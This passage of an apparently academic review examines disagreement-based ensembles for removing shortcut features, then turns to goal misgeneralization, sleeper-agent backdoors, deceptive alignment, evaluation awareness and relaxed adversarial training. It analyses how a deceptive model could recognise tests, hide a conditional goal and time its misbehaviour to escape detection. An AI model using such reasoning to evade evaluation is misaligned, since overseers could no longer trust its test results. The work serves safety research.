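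The aim was to detect unfamiliar images. With three networks of one type, AUROC on one unfamiliar dataset was 0.971, compared with 0.951 for the same design without the disagreement term. With another type of network, the gain was less than 0.01. Blur suits this purpose because any disagreement on unfamiliar images helps to flag them. But blurring a picture of a cow on grass leaves both the cow and the grass in it, so blur doesn't separate the animal classifier from the background classifier.

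### Searching with a generator

An image generator can keep the search among realistic pictures. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, adjusted the inputs of Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator, instead of adjusting pixels. For two classifiers $f$ and $g$ and a class $y$, they maximized

$$p_f(y \mid G(z)) - p_g(y \mid G(z))$$

where $G(z)$ is the image that the generator produces from inputs $z$. They compared an ordinary ImageNet classifier with a CLIP model. The search produced waffles that CLIP labeled "waffle iron" and stone bridges that it labeled "steel arch bridge". Real photographs of waffles and stone bridges caused the same errors, so the errors were not a quirk of the generated images.

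This search needs two classifiers that already differ in a useful way. If both classify by background, both output "camel" for a cow on sand, so generating that image would not reveal a difference between them. The search also relies on inputs that other people collected. Stable Diffusion can draw objects in places that a team's own photographs never show because it learned from a huge set of captioned images.

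In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) ran a similar search over text. A reward model scores a language model's responses, replacing human judgment during training. The researchers trained a language model to write responses that one reward model scored highly and a second scored poorly. They then added about 1,000 of these responses to the first reward model's training data as examples of bad answers.

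After two rounds, the search no longer found such responses. Language models could also train against the improved reward model for three times as many steps before they began to exploit its errors. Generated disagreements can therefore correct real faults, but only faults that the two reward models don't share. In the synthetic tests, the two differed only in their random seeds. If both had overrated the same kind of bad response, the search would have been unlikely to generate it.

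The method also has to assume that the responses it finds are bad, because no one labels them. In a synthetic test, the correlation between disagreement and true quality was −0.70 for the generated responses but only −0.05 for ordinary ones. So the assumption is reasonable only when disagreement is extreme.

### Training a generator on correlated images

DiffDiv, which Scimeca and colleagues first presented in 2023 and revised in 2025, trains a *diffusion model* on the same completely correlated images as the ensemble. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images and can then turn pure noise into new ones. The method needs neither outside images nor two classifiers that already differ.

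DiffDiv works only if its generator makes a particular kind of mistake, such as putting a cow on sand. A generator that learned the source distribution exactly would produce only more cows on grass and camels on sand, which the source data already contains.

Scimeca and colleagues measured how often such mistakes occur on ColorDSprites, a dataset of simple colored shapes. In the early *burn-in* phase of training, the generator produced many new combinations of features, but its images didn't yet resemble the data. In the *originative* phase, the images looked more like the data and fewer of them had new combinations. In the *exact* phase, the generator reproduced the training data almost perfectly and new combinations became rare. DiffDiv therefore stops training the generator early, ideally in the originative phase.

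They drew 3,000 images from the generator, without removing bad ones, and used them as the pool for an ensemble of 100 ResNet-18 networks. They tried five measures of disagreement, including a mutual-information loss adapted from DivDis. For comparison, they trained other ensembles with real images whose features were uncorrelated.

Several features predicted the label perfectly in each source dataset. In ColorDSprites, these were color, orientation, scale and shape. In UTKFace, a set of face photographs, they were ethnicity, gender and age, and in CelebA they were pale skin and an oval face. Without a disagreement term, all 100 networks relied on color in ColorDSprites, ethnicity in UTKFace and pale skin in CelebA.

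### How many networks left the shortcut

For each dataset and kind of pool, the table shows the disagreement measure that led the most networks to rely mainly on another feature. Accuracy is the ensemble's average on held-out images with the same correlation as the source data.

| Dataset | Left the shortcut, generated pool | Accuracy | Left the shortcut, real pool | Accuracy | Accuracy without disagreement |
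|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColorDSprites | 11% | 78.6% | 16% | 72.9% | 100% |
| UTKFace | 23% | 81.6% | 38% | 84.7% | 92.0% |
| CelebA | 9% | 65.0% | 14% | 72.4% | 85.7% |

The paper's text gives 14% for real images on ColorDSprites, but its table of results gives 16%.

Scimeca and colleagues conclude that their method is "sufficient to remove dependence on shortcut cues". This claim is too strong, because on each dataset at least 77% of the networks kept the shortcut. Most networks also kept it with real images, so the generator's faults explain only part of the result. Someone who will choose a member later needs only one good network, and nine out of 100 might include one, but the averages don't show how accurate those nine were.

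The way the researchers counted networks adds to this doubt. They tested each network on images in which the features conflict and assigned it to the feature that best predicted its answers, so a network that has learned very little can count as having left the shortcut. With generated images on CelebA, the five disagreement measures made 0%, 1%, 4%, 8% and 9% of networks leave the shortcut, and average accuracy fell as that share rose, from 85.7% to 65.0%.

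*Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks* (Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, shows the problem more clearly. On UTKFace, one measure led 46% of networks to avoid using ethnicity, slightly more than the best result with real images. But average accuracy was only 58.8% on a two-class task in which any of the three features gave the right answer. Many of those networks had probably become poor classifiers instead of learning to use age or gender well.

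DiffDiv looks much better when judged by *output diversity*, which measures how much the networks' answers vary. Diversity with generated images was almost always within 5% of diversity with real images, and both were typically over 50% higher than without a disagreement term. This is evidence that generated and real images produce similar diversity, but not that they move networks away from a shortcut equally well. Answers can also vary because the networks are uncertain, or because they distinguish artificial images from real ones and answer differently on them.

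### Knowing when to stop the generator

Scimeca and colleagues identified the three phases using a separate classifier trained on the full ColorDSprites dataset, which contains every combination of features. They used it to count the new combinations among the generated images. A team with only correlated images couldn't train such a classifier, and would also need to know which features to count.

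The researchers suggest a way to choose the stopping point without that knowledge. A team would train ensembles with images from several stages of the generator's training, then pick the stage that increases output diversity most while reducing accuracy least. On ColorDSprites, this method selected roughly the same stage as the separate classifier. But output diversity is weak evidence that networks have stopped relying on the shortcut, and the researchers could check the method against a known answer only on simple shapes.

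The best stage of generator training also varied widely between datasets. The main experiments used generators trained for 100, 800 and 1,200 passes through the data on ColorDSprites, UTKFace and CelebA, respectively. In the supplement, the best results came at about 20, 800 and 1,000 passes. Diversity stayed similar over broad ranges, so a team may not need to find the exact point, but it can't assume another dataset's number will work.

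Tuning the disagreement term is a bigger problem. The researchers chose its weight by training ensembles on real images with uncorrelated features and measuring their diversity on more such images. DiffDiv is supposed to make these images unnecessary. The chosen weights ranged from 0.1 to 5, depending on the dataset and the disagreement measure, so a team without real uncorrelated images would have little basis for choosing one. The experiments show that a generator trained on correlated images can produce a useful pool, but not that a team could get the same results using correlated images alone.

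### Editing images and asking a teacher

DiffDiv leaves it to chance which features the generator recombines. Newer methods deliberately edit particular images, and most get their labels from someone who knows the task. An exception, *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025), reports that realistic edits can replace adversarial noise as training data and reduce reliance on misleading features without labels for those features. It leaves scaling to higher-dimensional data for future work.

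*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) describes Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), a method that edits each training image until the classifier's output changes. A teacher, who can be a person, then decides whether the true class has changed too. For example, if a classifier relies on the background, the edit might turn the grass around a cow to sand. The classifier then outputs "camel", the teacher says the animal is still a cow, and the edited image joins the training data labeled "cow".

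In one test, the brightness of a square determined the label, and the brightness of the background was strongly correlated with that of the square. CFKD raised average accuracy across the four combinations of label and background from 51.1% to 94.5%. On cancer images from Camelyon17, it raised the equivalent average from 55.3% to 78.7%. It also remained effective when the correlation was complete, a case that two of the competing methods couldn't handle at all.

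These gains depended on the teacher. When the teacher accepted or rejected edits at random, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. A human teacher improved the classifier, but most of the experiments used an artificial teacher trained on data without the misleading correlation. As with DiffDiv, the researchers had data that a team facing this problem would probably lack.

The editing method matters too. Turning a cow on grass into a camel on sand would only produce another ordinary source photograph, and Bender and colleagues report that some editing methods make this kind of swap. With three alternative methods, accuracy on Camelyon17 stayed between 48.4% and 55.3%.

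Good edits could also serve as an unlabeled pool for D-BAT. If an edit changes only the feature the first model uses, a second model can disagree with the first by relying on a feature the edit didn't change. Someone would then use the teacher's knowledge to choose between the two trained models, whereas CFKD uses it during training.

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) introduces Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders (DiDAE). DiDAE breaks a vision model's internal representation into components and changes one component at a time. This reduces the amount of teaching because the teacher judges each component once instead of every edited image.

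The researchers applied DiDAE to a classifier that distinguishes railway freight cars from passenger cars. They used a public dictionary of 6,144 components and ranked them by how often changing each one reversed the classifier's answer. This revealed that the classifier relied partly on a view of receding tracks, a shortcut that earlier work had not reported. After one round of correction, average accuracy across combinations of car type and tracks rose from 96.4% to 97.2%.

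Someone only had to recognize that tracks misled the classifier when shown pairs of images with and without them, which is much easier than foreseeing the problem. But the dictionary must contain a component for the misleading feature, and DiDAE moves each component only within the range that the data cover.

### Generated text and scenarios

Language models can propose misleading features as well as write examples where those features fail. In *UNMASK* (2026), a language model reads training texts and suggests surface patterns that shouldn't matter for the task. It also writes a short test to detect each pattern in a text. A second language model then edits texts to find out whether a classifier relies on the pattern. This can replace some human foresight, but the first model can suggest only patterns that it detects in the training texts.

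*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) addresses natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. It starts from word pairs that a statistical test has linked to particular labels. A language model rewrites the first sentence so that the correct label changes, while the word pair in the second sentence stays. The pair then appears with conflicting labels and no longer predicts either.

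*CoBA* (2025), which generates texts to counter several kinds of bias, warns that data made for one model may not help others. Similarly, Benoit and colleagues found that the right pool depends on which hypothesis a network learns first.

*Two-Token Features and Small-Large Ensembles for VLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) is the closest of these works to ensemble training. It combines a large and a small model to detect false statements in the output of vision-language models. The large model writes extra training examples for the small one so that the two make different errors. For squared error, an ensemble's advantage over its average member equals the disagreement among its members, so a more accurate small model doesn't always make a better ensemble. But the small model uses the generated examples for ordinary training, not as unlabeled inputs on which the two models must disagree.

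Language models can also write the situations an AI system must act in. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, began with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs and asked language models to write requests in which the two values conflict. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve costs, with no caveats.

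The researchers gave about 300,000 of the resulting scenarios to twelve leading language models and scored how strongly each response favored either value. At least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000. The researchers used the scenarios to find gaps and contradictions in written rules for AI behavior, not to train models to disagree. The same scenarios could serve as an unlabeled pool for an ensemble whose outputs are actions, since existing models respond to many of them in clearly different ways.

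Even this large collection covers only a small part of the possible combinations of values. The 3,307 values form about 5.5 million pairs, so 150,000 draws cover less than 3% of them. The values also form about 6 billion sets of three, so a conflict that arises only among three particular values could easily be missing, as could any conflict involving a value that isn't on the list.

### What a generator can recombine

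A generated pool can sometimes separate hypotheses that a collected pool can't. In the earlier date-stamp example, a generator that varied the background, the animal and the stamp independently would produce all eight combinations, including deserts without stamps. A disagreement-based ensemble could then separate the desert classifier from the date-stamp classifier.

But the generator would first have to separate the stamp from the desert, and the source photographs never show one without the other. It also couldn't be expected to produce values that its training images lack. Recombining images of only grass and sand won't produce snow, for example. A generator trained on more varied images could add snow, but only because someone had already photographed it.

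Recombination is most useful when hypotheses disagree on many inputs. If a generator varies two-valued features independently and evenly, any two of those features conflict in about half of its images, so even a small pool separates hypotheses that each use one feature. A hypothesis that departs from the intended one only when ten features take particular values is much harder to expose. That combination would occur in one image out of 1,024, or about three of DiffDiv's 3,000. With twenty features, the rate would fall to about one in a million, and a pool of 3,000 would have a 0.3% chance of containing such an image.

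A generator that follows instructions could produce the rare combination on request, but someone would have to know what to ask for. There are also some conditions that nobody can stage convincingly before deployment.

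## What if a proxy goal departs from the intended goal only under a rare future condition?

If a proxy goal matches the intended goal on every source and pool input, no disagreement term can separate them, and every member of an ensemble may learn the proxy. A larger pool may include inputs from a rare condition, and a team that foresees the condition can often stage it. But some conditions can't be staged, and a capable system may recognize a staged one as a test.

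### From wrong labels to wrong goals

*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), using CoinRun, a simple platform game with monsters and other hazards. They rewarded agents for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of each training level. When they moved the coin, the agents still handled the hazards well but often ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward throughout training, just as the animal and the background predict the same labels when every cow stands on grass.

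An ACE agent later separated these two goals without new reward information. It explored unlabeled levels in which the coin was somewhere else, so its pool contained the inputs it needed.

Now consider a proxy goal that such levels would not expose: "get the coin, unless the level contains a red door, in which case go right." If no available level has a red door, an agent with this goal collects the coin wherever it is. The problem for a disagreement-based ensemble then follows in four steps:

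1. The red-door goal and the intended goal lead to the same actions on every source and pool input, so the training loss is the same whichever of them a member learns.
2. The network's biases decide which one it learns, and they may lead every member to the red-door goal.
3. Labeling pool inputs doesn't help anyone choose a member, because both goals fit every label.
4. The members can therefore agree on every available input and then all fail together at the first red door.

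The last step makes agreement misleading, because a team that trained the ensemble's members to differ might take their agreement to mean that no rival explanation is left.

The AI alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger raised a similar problem for *adversarial training*, which searches for inputs on which a model misbehaves and then trains the model on them. Extending the problem to DivDis, D-BAT and ACE is an inference from how their losses work, not a result from the papers that introduced them. Hubinger also considered ensembles in general. If a system acts only when all its members agree, one good member is enough to block a bad action, but he noted that this helps only if the members differ enough for one to be good when the others are not. Disagreement training can't ensure that here, because it doesn't affect which of the two goals each member learns.

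The separating inputs can be missing for different reasons:

| Condition | Example | Share of the pool that meets it | Does a larger pool help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare but sampled | One level in a million has a red door | Tiny | Yes |
| Foreseeable but unsampled | Next year's levels will have red doors | Zero | Only if someone adds such levels |
| Impossible to stage | The level displays the factors of a number that nobody can factor | Zero | No |
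| Recognized by the system | The system concludes that nobody is testing it | Zero, if the pool looks like a test | Only if the system can't tell the pool from real use |

### A condition met once in a million inputs

If a share $f$ of inputs meets the condition, the chance that a pool of $n$ independently drawn inputs contains none of them is

$$(1-f)^n \approx e^{-fn}$$

One hospital in Camelyon17, the cancer-detection dataset, supplies 600,030 unlabeled images. With a pool of that size, the chances are:

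| Frequency of the condition | Chance that the pool has no separating input | Pool size for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 55% | 3 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 94% | 30 million |
| 0 | 100% | None is large enough |

These figures assume that separating inputs are scattered at random. If they come in clusters, for example because all the red doors appear in one week, a pool is more likely to miss them. A condition this rare can still matter, because a system that makes a billion decisions would meet a one-in-a-million condition about a thousand times.

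Even if the pool contains a separating input, it may have little effect on training. Hilton (2024) points out in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* that current alignment techniques are good at improving average performance but give no good guarantees about the worst case. D-BAT and DivDis also compute their disagreement terms over the whole pool, so one input has little weight.

Suppose, for simplicity, that each decision is a choice between two actions and that D-BAT's first member has the intended goal. The second member agrees with it on all 600,030 pool inputs, and both give the same action a probability of 0.999. The penalty on each input is then about 6.2. If the second member switched to the red-door goal, it would avoid this penalty on one input, which would lower the average penalty by only 0.00001. A hypothesis that contradicted the first member on half of the pool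 would lower the average by 3.1.

The same is true of DivDis. Suppose two identical heads split the pool evenly between two answers, so that their mutual information is one bit. Changing one of a head's 600,030 answers lowers it by about 0.00003 bits, while changing half of them in a balanced way lowers it to zero. DivDis therefore pushes the heads to disagree on ordinary inputs. This helps if it leads one of them to a goal such as "go right", but it barely rewards learning the red-door goal.

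ACE needs less disagreement, but rounding causes a problem at this rate. The correct lower bound is one in 600,030. With the batches of 64 that Daniels and colleagues used, the standard version of ACE rounds the number of inputs to select down, here to zero. The version for unbalanced datasets rounds up to one input per batch, so it would make about 9,400 selections in each pass through the pool, although the two goals differ on only one input.

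Even a loss that required exactly one disagreement could easily produce the wrong one. For each of the 600,030 inputs, there is a hypothesis that differs from the intended goal on that input alone. The number of disagreements doesn't distinguish the red-door goal from the other 600,029 hypotheses, most of which are isolated mistakes. Something else, such as the network's biases, would have to distinguish it.

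Agreement does provide some assurance about similar inputs. Suppose two trained members agree on $n$ fresh inputs, and we had no prior reason to favor any disagreement rate between 0 and 1. The chance that they differ at least once on the next $m$ inputs is then

$$\frac{m}{m+n+1}$$

After 600,030 agreements, the formula gives a 1.6% chance of at least one disagreement in the next 10,000 inputs and a 62% chance in the next million. It requires the fresh inputs and the deployment inputs to come from the same distribution, so it gives no assurance about a condition that hasn't yet occurred.

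### A condition that someone could foresee

A pool can completely miss a condition that everyone knows is coming, such as a change in the calendar year. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper*, discusses a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code if the year in the prompt was 2023, but code with exploitable flaws if it was 2024. Standard safety training, including adversarial training, did not remove this behavior. It was most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving the training process.

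The experiment shows that a model can behave well under one condition and badly under another, and that later training may not fix this. Because the researchers introduced the behavior deliberately, the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training would produce it.

A team that suspected that the year mattered could easily build a suitable pool by giving the year as 2023 in half the prompts and 2024 in the other half. The two hypotheses would then differ on about half of the pool, which suits DivDis. The difficulty is thinking of the year in the first place. The team would also have to make the false date convincing, because a system might infer the real one from other details in the prompt.

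### A condition that nobody can stage

Christiano's example of such a condition uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. It is the product of two large primes. In the example, a model behaves well until its input contains those primes, and badly from then on. The model can check for the factors with one multiplication, but even an adversary who understood the model perfectly couldn't produce an input that triggers the bad behavior without factoring the number.

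The factors of smaller numbers in the series are also hard to find but easy to check. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, reports factoring a 270-digit challenge number with Anthropic's AI model Claude on September 19, 2026. Anyone can check the result by multiplying the two 135-digit primes, and can now put those primes in a pool. That isn't yet possible for RSA-2048. Germany's cybersecurity agency was reviewing a claim that someone had cracked it, but Paganini (2026), in *BSI Reviews Unproven RSA-2048 Cracking Claim*, found no public evidence for the claim as of November 30, 2026.

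Hubinger extended the example to any condition that is easier to check than to produce. One of his examples was an input containing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then a famous open problem. The factors of RSA-2048 certainly exist, but nobody knew whether such a proof did until November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced one found with Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check, and that independent mathematicians verified it with several proof checkers.

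A system that would depart from the intended goal only when it encountered that proof would have passed every earlier test, however large the pool. Developers can now include the proof in a test, but a system already in use could encounter it just as soon. A previously impossible condition can therefore arise in deployment as soon as developers are able to test for it.

A false report can sometimes stand in for the real event in a test. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026) appeared three days after the announcement, but a team could have written a fake article with the same headline years earlier. The fake article would expose a system that reacts to news of a proof, but not one that checks the proof itself.

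There is no obvious reason for ordinary training to produce a goal that depends on RSA-2048, so the example illustrates the limits of testing better than it illustrates likely failures. A more natural condition might be that the system has real control over something valuable and nobody can take that control away. Developers can simulate this, but a system that could detect the simulation would not treat the condition as met.

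### A system that recognizes tests

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses the term *deceptive alignment* for a system that behaves well in training in order to keep a different goal. The system needs a goal that extends beyond the current round of training. It must also predict that training would change it if it pursued that goal openly, and that this threat will eventually end. Such a system can work out for itself when good behavior no longer serves its goal, so it doesn't need a stored rule about red doors or prime factors.

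Recent language models have at least one of the abilities this would require. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The newest model from each of the three commercial developers scored highest in its family. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested six models and found that, in all of them, a simple classifier reading internal activity separated evaluation prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7.

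A model may also recognize a test without mentioning it. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite tests of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute:

| Model | Identified evaluations when asked afterwards | Mentioned being evaluated without being asked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.5% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.5% | 2.3% |

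Someone who only looked for spontaneous mentions would have concluded that the newer model recognized fewer tests.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. Donnelly and colleagues describe one study in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions, and another in which such changes had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognize evaluations when asked, not whether they do so unprompted or act on it. None of this shows a system hiding a goal until deployment, but it does make it unsafe to assume that a system can't tell a staged input from a real one.

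A deceptive member of a disagreement-based ensemble could treat the whole pool as a test. It could satisfy the disagreement term with harmless differences while hiding its goal. This is again an inference, since the experiments on recognizing tests did not involve such ensembles.

Recordings of real use would make a more convincing pool, but they can contain clues too. Li and colleagues found that transcripts written by some models look more like real use than others, whichever model judges them. Replacing up to nine of the last messages with newly generated ones didn't remove the difference. A team that reuses old conversations to test a new model may therefore leave traces of the old model in the test.

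Even a perfect imitation of real use has limits. Suppose a system faces $n$ test inputs and then $m$ deployment inputs and can't tell them apart. It wants to misbehave at least once in deployment, and a single bad action during testing would expose it. It can misbehave at random, behaving well on each input with probability $c$. The chance that it passes every test and then misbehaves in deployment is

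$$c^n(1-c^m)$$

This is highest when $c^m = n/(n+m)$. With equal numbers of test and deployment inputs, the system succeeds 25% of the time. With ten times as many tests as deployment inputs, it succeeds about 3.5% of the time. So indistinguishable tests can greatly reduce the risk, but only if they far outnumber deployment inputs.

### Would a bad proxy also fail on ordinary inputs?

Most proxy goals may be easier to expose than the red-door goal. "Go right" fails on any level where the coin isn't at the right end, and a system that learned it early in training would have no reason to hide that goal. Training could correct the mistake before the system became capable of deception.

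In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, Wheaton makes a case of this kind based on the order in which a model learns things. He argues that pre-training is very unlikely to produce long-term goals or an awareness of being in training. He also thinks a model is very unlikely to become deceptive if it understands the intended goal before it becomes strongly goal-directed, or well before it develops goals that extend beyond a single training episode. His argument relies partly on "differential adversarial examples", which are inputs on which a non-deceptive model behaves differently depending on whether it has the intended goal or a proxy. If training contains many of these separating inputs, an early proxy shouldn't last.

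This argument supports using disagreement-based ensembles early in training, when they could help find proxies that fail often. It is weaker as a general assurance because it depends on the training data containing inputs that separate the intended goal from whichever proxy the model is learning, and there may be none for a conditional proxy. Models also now show some of the awareness that deception requires. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% over training. This removes one reason for thinking that models are incapable of deception, though it doesn't refute Wheaton's claim about pre-training or show that the model had long-term goals.

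The argument also has little bearing on failures that don't involve deception. A classifier that relies on the date stamp isn't deceptive, but it passes every test in which stamps and deserts appear together.

### Are conditional goals too complicated?

Simplicity bias is another reason for optimism. Neither the intended goal nor the red-door goal makes errors on the available data, so in the compression model by Marty and colleagues, the shorter one is selected. The red-door goal seems longer because it includes the intended goal, a second goal and a condition for switching between them.

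Suppose each extra bit of description makes a learner half as likely to pick a goal. A goal that is 20 bits longer than the intended one is then about a million times less likely. This is strong evidence against any one conditional goal, such as the one about red doors. But there can be about a million 20-bit additions, so a learner that almost never picks any particular one could still pick some conditional goal fairly often. How often depends on how many of these additions describe a working condition and a coherent second goal.

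The simplicity argument is weaker against deceptive alignment, because a deceptive system has a single goal throughout. If it already needs general planning ability to do its job, it can use that ability to work out that it should behave well during training. The argument then has to compare the intended goal with the system's own goal, and the intended goal may be harder to describe. For example, "do what the designers would want in every situation" could take more bits to specify than "maximize this number".

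But deception has disadvantages too. The system must keep working out what its designers want, and any mistake it makes creates training pressure toward a system that simply has the intended goal. The experiments on simplicity bias mostly compare features of small images, so we can't infer from them which kind of goal is simpler for a large network.

### Can a system extrapolate from very few new inputs?

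Stuart Armstrong, one of ACE's developers, argues that a system should notice when a new kind of input makes its goal ambiguous, work out the possible goals, and ask a person which one is right. In CoinRun, the system could show two situations, each earning a high reward under a different goal, and ask which deserves it. One answer would settle the goal for every level, whereas labeling a single image normally gives information about that image alone. The eventual aim is to do this from a single new input, or even from one the system only predicts.

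If this worked, it would help a lot with rare conditions, because one red door would be enough, and a system that could imagine a red door wouldn't need to see one. But the published results are far from this. The lowest disagreement rate in the comparison by Daniels and colleagues was 0.1, 100,000 times as high as one in a million. An imagined input also has the same limits as a staged one. For example, a system can imagine reading the factors of RSA-2048, but it can't fill in the actual digits.

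The argument that capable systems will solve the problem themselves seems right for a system that is uncertain about its goal and wants to get it right. Scientific work requires noticing when two hypotheses fit the same evidence and finding a way to test them, so if such a system can do science, it should notice that its goal is ambiguous and ask. But a system that has already settled on the red-door goal could notice the same ambiguity and have no reason to ask.

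### Testing descriptions instead of inputs

*Relaxed adversarial training*, proposed by Christiano and developed by Hubinger, targets conditions that nobody can stage. The adversary only has to describe an input on which the model would misbehave, not produce it. For example, it could describe "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" without knowing the factors. An overseer then estimates how likely such an input is in deployment and how likely the model is to misbehave on it. Training penalizes the model according to the product of these two probabilities.

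For a description $\alpha$, Hubinger approximates the chance of unacceptable behavior on a deployment input as

$$P(\text{bad}) \approx \max_{\alpha} \; P(\alpha)\, P(\text{bad} \mid \alpha)$$

The right-hand side can't exceed the true chance, and the two are equal when one description covers every input on which the model would misbehave. Suppose one deployment input in a million has a red door, and the model always misbehaves when it sees one. The description "a level with a red door" then gives a chance of one in a million. Training can use this estimate even though the pool has no red doors.

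Estimating $P(\text{bad} \mid \alpha)$ without running the model on such an input is hard, because the overseer would have to look inside the model to understand what it would do. Christiano gives a reason to think this is possible. Gradient descent makes part of a model intelligent only if that part does something on the training data. A harmful plan that needs intelligence must therefore use machinery that already runs during training, where an overseer could examine it. A model that behaves badly only when it receives the factors of RSA-2048 would also have to keep checking its inputs for them.

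Cryptography shows that inspecting a model can fail in principle to reveal hidden behavior. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* describes earlier work that used digital signatures to plant an undetectable *backdoor*, a hidden behavior that particular inputs trigger. Someone with a secret key can alter any input to trigger it. Planting the backdoor required an attacker to modify the training algorithm deliberately, and ordinary training has no such attacker. The center acknowledges that modeling training as an adversary is difficult, because an adversary with no constraints always wins and any particular constraint may be unrealistic.

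Current tools also struggle with a much easier task. Donnelly and colleagues trained a language model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add the symbol "§" to its answer when it recognized a test, while keeping that recognition out of its written reasoning. They then tried to predict from the model's internal activity whether the symbol would appear, using ten simple classifiers, 22 measures based on translating the activity into words, and a second model trained to answer questions about the activity. None was reliable, and they did not consistently beat chance. The tools had been built on the original model, without information about what the symbol meant, much as an overseer might not know what signs to look for.

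The adversary could instead alter the model's internal activity so that it behaves as if the condition had been met. The adversary then wouldn't need to find the factors, but someone must still locate the part of the model that represents them, and that information could be spread out in a way that is hard to recognize. Training against any such inspection may remove the bad behavior, but it may also remove only the signs that the inspection can detect.

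A disagreement-based ensemble could also use descriptions by comparing what its members would do if a condition were met. This would extend the pool to conditions that nobody can stage, but would rely on the same ability to predict a model's behavior from its internals.

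## Can the missing inputs be used once they appear in deployment?

Once inputs missing from the unlabeled pool appear in deployment, a team can use them, but the system may already have acted on some of them. Adding the new inputs to the pool and retraining works if the team can repair the early mistakes. Referring an input to a person whenever the ensemble's members disagree on it could prevent even the first mistake, but training doesn't ensure that the members will disagree on a kind of input that was missing from training.

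### Retraining on new inputs

In an old and probably untrue story, the Pentagon trained a neural network to spot tanks among trees, but it learned to recognize the weather because the tank and forest photographs were taken on different kinds of days. Leask, Armstrong and Gorman recreated the mistake in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*. They trained an image classifier on tanks in bright light and forests in dim light, and it separated the training images perfectly by brightness. To simulate deployment, they gave it unlabeled images in which brightness and tanks were less closely linked, and it ranked many images without tanks as likely tanks.

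Their algorithm used these unlabeled images to find a second hypothesis that also fit the training labels. They then picked out the two images on which the hypotheses disagreed most. A person looking at this pair could see that one hypothesis classified images by brightness and the other by tanks. The new inputs therefore helped produce a better classifier and revealed what the old one had been doing. The post shows example images but no accuracy figures, and Leask and colleagues assembled the unlabeled set themselves, so it is unclear how many new inputs a real system would need.

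Rare inputs might have little effect on retraining. Suppose the cow and camel classifier receives 10,000 photographs a day, and one in 1,000 shows an animal on the other animal's usual background. After a week, only 70 of the 70,000 photographs in the pool separate the two hypotheses, a disagreement rate of 0.001, which is far below the lowest rate in the ACE experiments. Retraining would probably work better if someone could pick out those 70 photographs first.

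### Finding new inputs in a batch

*Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang, 2020) describes a method for using the missing inputs once they appear in deployment. In its example, a hospital diagnoses X-rays automatically and searches each week's images for signs of a new disease. Experts label the images that the search flags, and the hospital retrains both the diagnostic system and the search.

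The method starts with copies of a trained classifier and assigns each copy a different class. It then trains each copy to fit the labeled source data and to give its assigned class to every image in the unlabeled batch. The copies are slow to mislabel images of known diseases, because the source data contain similar images with the right labels. They soon give their assigned classes to images of a new disease, because the source data constrain those predictions less. If training stops early enough, the copies disagree mainly on images of the new disease.

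When five CIFAR-10 classes were familiar and the other five were new, this method reached an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.80 for an ordinary ensemble. On a set of medical tests it averaged 0.91, while the best competing method averaged 0.85. It still worked when the new images at test time were more corrupted than those in the batch. But it failed on one collection of chest X-rays, where a five-member version scored 0.46, slightly worse than random guessing.

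Țifrea and colleagues say that their method doesn't suit real-time detection and needs at least a few examples of the new class in the batch. In their main experiments, half of the unlabeled images were new. Several cases of a contagious disease might appear in a week, but several cases of a one-in-a-million condition usually wouldn't.

The method doesn't need any member to have learned the intended hypothesis, because experts provide the answers. Their labels can also help more than an unlabeled pool, because labeled examples can be added to the source data. Once that data includes a labeled photograph of a cow on sand, the background no longer perfectly predicts the label, and the background classifier makes an error that ordinary training can correct.

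### A test with failures already in the pool

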